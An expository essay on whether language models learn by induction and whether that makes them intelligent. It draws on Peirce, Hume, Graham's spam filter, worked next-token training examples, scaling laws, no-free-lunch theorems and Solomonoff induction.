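# Whether AI systems learn inductively from data, and in what sense they are intelligent

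## Induction, skill and general intelligence

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their abilities from examples. Older AI programs mostly followed instructions that people wrote by hand. Nearly all the systems people now call "AI" come from machine learning, especially the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and it gets good at this by training on an enormous amount of writing.

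People who claim that AI systems learn inductively, generalizing from cases they have met to new ones, often also make a claim about what this learning produces. Some hold that enough skill of this kind is general intelligence, meaning an ability that carries over to a wide range of tasks, including new ones, while others hold that it is not general intelligence at all.

Whether AI systems learn inductively does not settle whether they are intelligent, nor the reverse. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes a strong case that language models infer inductively both while they train and each time they continue a text. One could accept this and still think the models no more intelligent than a spam filter, which can also learn by induction. Intelligence without induction is also at least conceivable. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that AI researchers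 once widely expected to solve the problem of intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as databases. Until the mid-1980s, their textbooks often did not mention learning at all. The programme fell well short of its aim, but the hope was not incoherent. Buchholz and Raidl, whose view Pietsch rejects, think that neural networks learn by refuting hypotheses, which also leaves open whether the networks are intelligent.

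The goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, for example, but people do many other things. People often argue that a language model isn't intelligent because developers trained it to predict the next word, so predicting words is all it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. The argument also overlooks the further training that comes after the prediction stage.

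### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished three kinds of inference by rearranging the same three sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, his example was a handful of balls from an urn. A bakery works equally well as an example.

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. For example, if all the corner bakery's loaves are sourdough, and the loaves on the kitchen table came from the corner bakery, then the loaves on the table are sourdough.

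Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general rule, where true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. For example, someone might observe that the loaves on a table are sourdough and came from the corner bakery, and infer that all the bakery's loaves are sourdough. This conclusion could be false, since the bakery may make rye on Saturdays. A more cautious person would infer only that the next loaf will be sourdough, which is also induction.

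Abduction reasons from the rule and the loaves back to where the loaves came from. All the bakery's loaves are sourdough, and the loaves on the table are sourdough, so they probably came from the bakery. This explanation is a guess, and it would be wrong if a housemate had baked them. Philosophers now usually use "abduction" to mean "inference to the best explanation", or accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. Peirce's own version was looser, and Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, finds no mention of a *best* explanation anywhere in his writings on the subject.

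Induction and abduction both go beyond what the premises contain, and new information can overturn either one. Flour all over the counter would overturn the bakery theory even if every premise were still true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) says that induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction appeals to explanatory merit. The distinction is narrow. By that definition, someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others makes an abduction if she concludes that all elephants are grey because this would best explain what she has seen. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated induction as a special kind of abduction.

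In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies inductive inference, and philosophers have never agreed on an answer. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. In Hume's own example, bread of a certain look has nourished people so far, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us. This inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and we would have to justify that assumption by either pure reasoning or experience. Pure reasoning cannot justify it, because nature could change course and the next loaf could be poison without any contradiction. Nor can experience, because arguing that the assumption has worked so far already takes the past as a guide to the future. Hume thought people would keep making such inferences anyway, out of custom or habit, a kind of instinct that no argument produces or prevents. His problem is about justification,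 so it counts no more against a machine doing induction than against a person doing it.

### Written rules and learned rules

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes filtering spam both ways. He began by writing software that looked for individual features of spam. Such rules work well at first. Checking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives (real messages marked as spam). But after about six months he still could not catch the last few percent of spam. Each time he made the rules stricter he lost more real mail, which for most people is far worse than receiving spam.

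Then he tried learning from examples. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts the program works out, for every word that is common enough, the probability that a message containing it is spam:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b and g are the word's counts in the spam and the good mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two piles. The 2 is a deliberate thumb on the scale in favour of innocence, and the program keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99. When a new message comes in, the program picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

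P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter classifies a message as spam if its spam probability is above 0.9. One message that Graham works through contained "promotion", with a probability of 0.99, and "shortest", with a probability of about 0.047. Those two words alone would give 0.83, which is below the threshold. The other thirteen words brought the combined probability to 0.9027, so the filter classified the message as spam.

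The learned filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. It also found clues that had not occurred to Graham, such as the string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. When spammers change their spelling, the filter's counts change too, whereas someone has to update a hand-written rule.

Graham still made many decisions himself. He chose to count words, settled by trial and error on doubling the good counts, and gave any word new to the filter a probability of 0.4. Every learning program contains such choices, and there are proofs that no program can learn without them.

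The filter has the same main parts as a language model, which is much larger. The *model* is the program that turns an input into an output, here a message into a probability. Its *parameters* are the numbers it got from the examples, here the table of word probabilities, and the 8,000 messages are its *training data*. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters. It is also a neural network, which means layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Graham told his filter to look at words, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neural network finds its own features. In a network that processes images, the early layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without anyone having coded either.

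To find out whether a model has learned anything that carries over to new cases, its developers test it on *held-out test data*, examples they kept out of its training. Testing Graham's filter on the same 8,000 messages would overstate its accuracy, because its table was built from them. His essay gives a miss rate but doesn't describe any such split, so the figure is better read as one man's experience with his own email than as the result of a controlled test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which different groups can run on different models to compare them. Chollet credits benchmarks with driving much of AI's progress, since they are cheap, repeatable and the same for everyone. He also notes that the winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, are often so specialised to the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind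 it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Suppose a chess program and a woman who took up chess at thirty can both beat everyone in the local club. They are equally skilled, if skill means reliable success at a given kind of task, but one can infer different things from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the woman must have learned it using abilities she could have applied to bridge or contract law, and her play is decent evidence that she has them. The program may owe its strength to rules of thumb written by a programmer, or to millions of recorded games, and it may be useless at everything else. Chollet, who draws this contrast, says developers can "buy" any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so one cannot tell from the score how the system would do at a task nobody had prepared it for.

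Such systems can still generalise, and Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game does not generalise at all, because it never meets a position it has not already covered. A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has never seen generalises locally, to new cases of a familiar task, as does Graham's filter. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly. The most general systems can take on entirely new tasks that bear only an abstract resemblance to anything they have met, and in 2019 Chollet thought that humans, and possibly some other animals, were the only examples. A spam filter can therefore generalise beyond its training data, but a claim of general intelligence requires much broader generalisation.

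Arguments of this type have long drawn the complaint that they move the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that every time somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right, because the intelligence shown by a chess program is that of the researchers who created it. He thinks people who complain of moving goalposts have confused the process of intelligence with its product. This seems correct for a program built by hand. It is less convincing for a system that did much of the learning itself, because part of the process then took place inside the machine. For such a system, we have to ask how much data it needed and how far what it learned carries over to new tasks.

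Not everyone agrees that intelligence is simply the efficient acquisition of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to this, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one way of showing intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that existing systems may trivially qualify as generally intelligent if the definition is based on performance, and that a test of skill acquisition using the abstract puzzles Chollet designed for this purpose may instead measure aptitude for those puzzles.

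Whichever definition of intelligence is used, a high test score can come from general ability or from preparation, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. This is a large part of why they disagree about whether a system is intelligent or only matches patterns. Millière and Buckner treat good performance as evidence of underlying competence, but they allow that further facts can overturn this evidence. They are equally cautious about failure, because a system may do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

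### The systems in dispute

These questions are pressing because the systems are capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that coding agents, which are models set up to carry out a job on their own, could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. As of December, agents often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have solved open problems in mathematics. The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* accepts the strong benchmark results and the correct solutions but denies that they amount to general intelligence.

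Its target is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a short article in *Nature* in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them calling the conclusion "straightforward". According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they use three increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than a single test. The first consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second consists of olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had already reached the first two levels.

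Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks does not entail artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that defining AGI by particular benchmarks loses the generality the term originally stood for. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that we also judge other people by their performance on increasingly hard tasks. But we know roughly how other people acquired their skills. A model trained on a large share of human writing may have already processed something very like the exam, and we should take that into account when interpreting its score.

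## How training on text produces a predictor

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text from books, encyclopedias and the internet. Graham had to sort his email into spam and good mail before his filter could learn from it, but nobody has to label the text used in pretraining, because the right answer is whatever comes next in the text.

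### One step of training

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "induction" is number 14,355 out of 50,257. Some current vocabularies have more than 200,000 tokens, according to Pietsch.

The training program then shows the network a stretch of text and hides the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", with "chocolate" hidden. From "I really like", the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token with score s has probability q equal to e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens.

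Next the program computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p(i) ln q(i)

Here q(i) is the probability the network gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that was actually there and 0 for all the others. Only that token's term remains, so the loss is −ln q for that token. The loss is zero if the network gave the token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

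Gradient descent then reduces the loss. For each number in the network, it calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly, and moves the number the opposite way. For the scores, the slope is the predicted probability minus the true one. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the step is 1.5 times the slope.

| Token | Probability before | Slope | Change in score | Probability after |
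|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate (correct) | 0.2 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| coffee | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mondays | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The loss falls from −ln 0.2, which is 1.61, to −ln 0.6, which is 0.51.

In real training, the program cannot set the scores directly, so it calculates the slope for each of the billions of parameters that produce them and adjusts the parameters instead. It also takes far smaller steps, because a jump this large to fit one sentence would worsen the predictions for others, such as "I really like coffee". Over many small steps, each token's probability settles near the frequency with which it follows such a context.

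To write text, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that means "stop". Pietsch notes that the writing is most human-like when the model sometimes picks a less probable token.

### From tallying to generalising

So far a simple table of counts might seem to do the same job. Its weakness shows up even with a very small body of text, such as these eight sentences:

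Cats sleep. Cats bite. Cats eat. Dogs sleep. Dogs bite. Trucks rust. Trucks stall. Vans rust.

A program that counts word pairs finds "dogs" followed once by "sleep" and once by "bite", so after "dogs" it gives each of those words a probability of 1/2 and every other word zero. If the next text contains "dogs eat", its loss is infinite. The traditional fix is to add 1 to every count. But then "eat" and "stall" both get a probability of 1/7 after "dogs", so the program still can't predict that dogs are more likely to eat than to stall. Graham's filter has the same limitation, since it treats all unseen words alike.

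A neural network represents each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts those numbers during training. A very small network could score a possible next word by multiplying the numbers in its vector by the matching numbers in the current word's vector and adding up the results. Each time "cats sleep" appears in the training text, gradient descent moves the vector for "cats" towards the one for "sleep". "Dogs sleep" has the same effect on the vector for "dogs", so the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" become more similar.

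Suppose "cats" and "dogs" both end up at (3, 0), and "trucks" and "vans" at (0, 3). Among the verbs, "sleep" and "bite" are at (1, 0), "eat" is at (0.8, 0), and "rust" and "stall" have 0 as their first number. After "dogs", the scores are 3 for "sleep" and "bite", 2.4 for "eat", and 0 for "rust" and "stall". The softmax gives "eat" a probability of 21% and "stall" 2%, although neither ever followed "dogs" in the text. The network has in effect pooled the five sentences about cats and dogs, one of which has "eat".

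This outcome isn't guaranteed. With longer vectors and enough training, a network could fit the eight sentences exactly and push the probability of "dogs eat" back towards zero. Whether it generalises depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to some generalisations rather than others that fit the data equally well. Large models also have to handle contexts much longer than one word. They use a mechanism called attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, including distant ones, before the network makes its prediction.

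### Prediction, compression and what the text is about

Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. If two people have the same predictor, one can send the other a text by using short codes for the tokens the predictor thinks likely and long codes for the rest. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the best code for a token of probability q takes about −log₂ q bits. The token "chocolate" takes 2.3 bits at a probability of 0.2 and 0.7 bits at 0.6. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the cross-entropy loss, so a model with half the loss can compress a text into half the space. As with other tests of a model, the comparison is fair only on held-out text.

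In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives this process most of the credit for modern AI. He thinks developers' other methods are mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Pietsch reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks compression produces something like intelligence because predicting the next word requires a model to discover the hidden laws that generated the data. For example, a model might have to complete sentences of the form "She had 734 euros and spent 258, which left her with". There are about 400,000 ways to subtract one three-digit number from another without going below zero. A network could store them all separately, but a procedure for subtraction takes up far less room and also works for problems that never came up in training. The same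 reasoning applies to a chess commentary or a medical case history, where knowing something about chess or disease would help predict the next word.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, add that text is an unusually good thing to predict. A model needs only simple word statistics to learn that "morning" often follows "Good", but language also contains abstractions that took many generations of people to work out. Their best example is number words, which nearly everyone can learn though few could invent them. People who lack these words struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live among people who count. On this view, a model that learns to predict language gets a compressed description of the world as people see it. The most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other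 data. Lupyan and colleagues describe this test but did not run it. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

The main objection is that a model might lower its loss by learning only surface regularities. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, critics of the AI industry, call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they rearrange the forms of words without understanding them or intending to communicate anything. The objection has a good technical basis. The loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, so two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. Most tokens are also fairly easy to predict from grammar and stock phrases, so the average loss can fall a long way before the model gets any better at subtraction. And the compression argument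 is about an ideal predictor, which gradient descent may never find.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, replies that the parrot description insults the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week, who can surely tell competent language from parroting. But that popularity is evidence about how well the models use language, whereas Bender and Hanna's claim is about what lies behind that use. A better reply is that the line between form and content is less clear than the objection requires. The small network above had only word order to learn from, yet it separated animals from vehicles. That is a very small piece of knowledge about the world, but it goes beyond spelling and grammar. Training a model to predict text favours representing the subject matter wherever shortcuts stop working. Experiments must test how often a given model has done so, one ability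 at a time.

### What models learn, and in what order

The loss usually falls smoothly during training, which gives little idea of what the model is learning at any point. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during pretraining. They tested about twenty copies of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, on 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chained simple tasks, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING".

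The models acquired these skills in a similar order. They learned to copy first, then to perform simple operations on words, pick facts out of a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge followed, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which would be 1 if they were identical, averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even though some models had trained mostly on ordinary prose and others on a lot of computer code. The models learned most chained tasks after learning the component tasks.

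Some of this is to be expected, because Liu and colleagues counted a skill as acquired when the model passed a fixed level of accuracy, and harder tasks tend to pass any fixed level later. When they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead, the orders in which models acquired skills no longer agreed. A model also probably couldn't produce "RUNNING" reliably without being able to do both halves of the task, unless it had memorised whole answers. The parts usually came first, which is some evidence against such memorising.

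Liu and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity while it did each task correctly. They used similarities in this activity between tasks to predict how accuracy on a chained task would develop over training, without testing the model on that task. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. So tasks that the network handles in similar ways tend to develop together, which would be odd if it were storing unrelated answers. However, the tasks are very simple, and the models are small by current standards.

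Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that language models learn the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones. A model may therefore start by learning surface regularities, much as the critics describe, and acquire less superficial abilities later, once it has used up the easy ways of lowering its loss.

### Grammar and the poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear, because it is limited and full of false starts, and adults seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. Yet children end up with rules that go well beyond this evidence. His best-known example is how questions are formed. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", which suggests the rule "move the first 'is' to the front". Applied to "The man who is tall is happy", that rule gives "Is the man who tall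 is happy?" Children don't make this mistake, although they hear few sentences that would teach them to avoid it. Chomsky concluded that they must be born knowing what kind of structure grammars have.

Language models are a problem for this argument because they start without a grammar and end up using language fluently. According to Lupyan, they need a general-purpose neural network that can track relations between distant words, a simple rule for reducing prediction error, and a body of text. Lupyan and colleagues point out that the same architecture can learn to classify images, so its design isn't specific to language.

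Some linguists deny that the models have learned grammar. Elliot Murphy and colleagues objected that ChatGPT could not draw the tree diagram that Chomsky's theory assigns to a sentence with several nested clauses. Lupyan answers that his five-year-old can't draw one either, but is a highly competent speaker. This seems right, since knowledge of explicit linguistic theory is a poor measure of whether someone can speak. Lupyan and others found that GPT-4 did better than people on a fairer test, which was to judge whether sentences are grammatical by the standard rules.

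The models also seem to learn grammar during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained gives ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities, but appears unable to classify sentences explicitly as grammatical or ungrammatical. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, models became able to separate grammar from meaning after a little further training on examples that contained no grammatical judgements, so this training presumably taught them to use what they had learned in pretraining.

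All this refutes the strong claim that no general-purpose learner could get grammar from examples. But Chomsky's argument is about children, who have far less language to learn from. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous estimate, has heard 73 million by the age of ten. Liu and colleagues studied training over a trillion tokens, which is about 750 billion words of English, or roughly ten thousand times as many.

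The gap shows that models get less out of each word than children do. If intelligence is the efficient acquisition of skills, as Chollet thinks, this counts heavily against them. But the gap doesn't show that a model needs a trillion tokens to learn grammar, because it also learns chemistry, programming and the capitals of countries from the same tokens. Children also have advantages other than an inborn grammar that could help explain the gap. They can see and touch the things people talk about, and when they ask for something, they can find out whether they were understood. Their brains were also shaped by evolution, while a network starts from random numbers. Lupyan and colleagues warn that differences like these make a like-for-like comparison difficult. To answer Chomsky directly, a general-purpose network would have to learn the grammar of a language from roughly what a child hears.

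### Scaling laws and the loss record of 2026

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a language model on new text falls in a remarkably regular way as developers make the model larger, give it more data or spend more computation on training. Each relationship is a power law. For computation C, the loss is proportional to C^(−z), where z is a small constant, and Pietsch reports that this held over eight orders of magnitude. If z is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and it takes another tenfold increase to lower it by 11% again. Later versions combine the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

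L = A/N^α + B/D^β + L∞

Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of training runs. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

These laws gave companies a reason to spend billions on larger models, but the laws don't account for the quality of the training examples. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured ability with ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the balance between data and design could be different for models as large as those companies now train. Still, the study suggests that much of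 the apparent progress in learning has come from choosing better training data.

Companies rarely publish the losses of their leading models. Pachocki did so on November 22, 2026, because he wants developers to use loss as a shared measure when they set safety limits. OpenAI measured 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Under a power law, steady growth in computation should not produce this acceleration,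 since each further improvement should take more computation than the last.

The factor of seven may be inaccurate for several reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but mentions another possible problem, which is that OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch would have hidden some real improvement and made progress in the earlier years look slower than it was.

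In any case, those years brought little improvement, since GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation: OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then benefited all at once from the research and computing power that had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If it is right, much of the factor of seven comes from how slow progress was before, and the recent pace may not last once OpenAI has caught up.

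A model's loss also gives only a partial idea of what the model can do. Raschka remarks on how well loss still tracks real-world performance, and Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not reflect what later training adds, including training by reward. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, for overall capability.

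## Why learning from examples needs prior assumptions

The eight sentences about cats, dogs and trucks do not settle whether dogs eat, so a network that learns from them has to rely on its inductive bias to answer. This is a small instance of Hume's problem of induction. In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer stated a version of the problem mathematically, in results known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

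### The no-free-lunch theorems

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. That leaves two untried kinds, A and B, and four possibilities for how they taste. Here is how three predictions would score on A and B in each case.

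| The truth | Prediction: neither is tasty | Prediction: both are tasty | Prediction: only B is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Only A is tasty | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only B is tasty | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both are tasty | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who dislikes six bowls and expects to dislike the rest is making an ordinary induction. On average, a person who takes the six bad bowls as a sign that the next two will be good does just as well.

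The general theorem covers any rule that turns training examples into predictions, and any training set that omits some of the possible inputs. If each input has one of two labels, the rule's accuracy on the omitted inputs averages 50% over all possible labellings, weighted equally. Among the labellings that agree with the training examples, exactly half give an omitted input one label and half give it the other, so any prediction about that input is right in half of them.

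Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Developers often choose between methods by checking which does best on data they kept out of training. If Wolpert is right, they have no formal reason to choose that method over the one that does worst.

But giving every labelling equal weight is a strong assumption. It means assuming that a coin toss decided the taste of each kind of bowl, in which case the first six bowls carry no information about the other two. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in terms of compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. At most one string in 1,024 has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than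 the string. So the theorem averages almost entirely over worlds with no pattern to find, whereas real datasets compress well.

Wolpert answered that his critics can't formally prove that our world is one of the patterned ones. This is true, but as Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, Wolpert hasn't justified the equal weights either, and his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on them.

A weaker result, which doesn't rely on averaging, is that for any algorithm whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Belot (2020) proves stronger results of this type in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. In his simplest case, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and succeeds if from some point on it predicts every next bit correctly. Any method succeeds on only a countable set of sequences (one that could be written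 as a numbered list) and fails on uncountably many. For every method, there is also some sequence on which it fails and another method succeeds.

### What can still be justified

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the theorems rule out a learner with no assumptions. They deny that this leaves all learning algorithms equally unjustified, because many standard algorithms take a model class as input along with the data. A model class is the set of candidate rules that the developer has decided to consider.

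The simplest such algorithm picks whichever candidate makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If there are |F| candidates and n examples, its expected error on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. Because of the logarithm, even a trillion candidates would raise it only to 3.7 points. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the *most* training mistakes would end up equally close to the worst candidate. So once someone has chosen a model class, they have a very good reason to prefer the algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest training mistakes.

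The guarantee requires at least one good candidate, since the algorithm can only choose the best of those it has. It also requires the examples and the new cases to come independently from the same source, which is itself an assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

This resembles a reply to Hume that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Hume looked for one principle, the uniformity of nature, behind all inductive inference. Sober accepts that every induction needs some assumption, but argues that it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Someone predicting the taste of oatmeal might assume that smell matters, and can examine that assumption without having to defend the uniformity of nature. But the evidence that smell matters presumably comes from an earlier induction, which had assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that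 this chain of assumptions may never end, and conclude that the theorems barely change Hume's problem.

### A predictor that includes every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to avoid choosing a narrow model class, which was to include every pattern that a computer program could generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the simplest version. It starts with a list of all computable predictors, meaning those that a program can carry out. Each one reads a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next bit. Predictor i gets a starting weight wᵢ above zero, and the weights add up to at most 1. The universal predictor combines them all, so the probability it gives to a whole sequence x is

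M(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x) + …

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to x. As the bits come in, predictors that gave high probabilities to what happened gain influence over the next prediction, and the others lose it.

The sum contains the term wᵢpᵢ(x), and no term is negative, so M(x) is at least wᵢpᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the probabilities into losses in bits, the same kind of loss that language models train on:

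loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + (−log₂ wᵢ)

If predictor i has a weight of 1/1024, the last term is 10 bits, so the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor over the entire sequence, however long it is. Suppose the sequence is 010101… for a million bits, and a predictor with that weight gets every bit right with certainty. The mixture then loses at most 10 bits, while someone who gave each bit a probability of 1/2 would lose a million. The same kind of bound holds for every predictor on the list, so the mixture does nearly as well as the best one, even if nobody knows in advance which one that is.

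But no computer can run this predictor. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given an argument that rules out any computable universal method. Belot quotes his conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we compute the probability the predictor gives to the next bit being 1, given the bits so far. If that is more than 1/2, we make the bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, since a program can build it, and another predictor could run that program and get every bit right.

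This argument doesn't apply to the universal mixture, but only because the mixture isn't computable. The standard version, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, mixes a wider class of predictors, including some that a computer can only approximate. Its own predictions still aren't computable. A program can get closer and closer to them but can never determine how close it is.

Many people have seen Solomonoff's theory as a mathematical foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. In the usual presentation, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so short programs count for more. Sterkenburg doubts that this preference for simplicity explains the theory's predictive success. The weighted mixture of programs eventually predicts well on every computable sequence because every computable predictor has *some* weight, and it would still do so if the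 weights favoured long programs over certain short ones. Which programs are short also depends on the programming language.

The weights affect how much the mixture loses before it learns the pattern. If the predictor that fits the pattern has a weight of one in a trillion, the mixture can lose about 40 bits, compared with 10 for a weight of one in a thousand. Favouring short programs therefore reduces the loss if a short program produces the true pattern, but increases it if the pattern needs a long program that would have had more weight under a different choice. We can't determine from Solomonoff's theory which of these to expect.

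Solomonoff also hoped that his predictor could be a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that, with a suitable choice of language, every computable method counts as an approximation, so the standard doesn't separate good methods from bad ones. Any approximation that someone can run is also computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to consider as many hypotheses as possible. The bound on extra loss still holds for smaller mixtures that computers can run, but someone has to choose which hypotheses to include.

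### Networks that can fit anything

Paul Graham chose his spam filter's assumptions himself, for example that word counts matter and word order doesn't. A neural network's assumptions are harder to identify. For a long time, the standard view was that they lay in the size of the model class. A learner that can express only a few rules is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck, so a good training score suggests that it will do well on new cases. A network with millions of parameters can express an enormous number of rules, but perhaps training only ever reaches a small, sensible subset of them.

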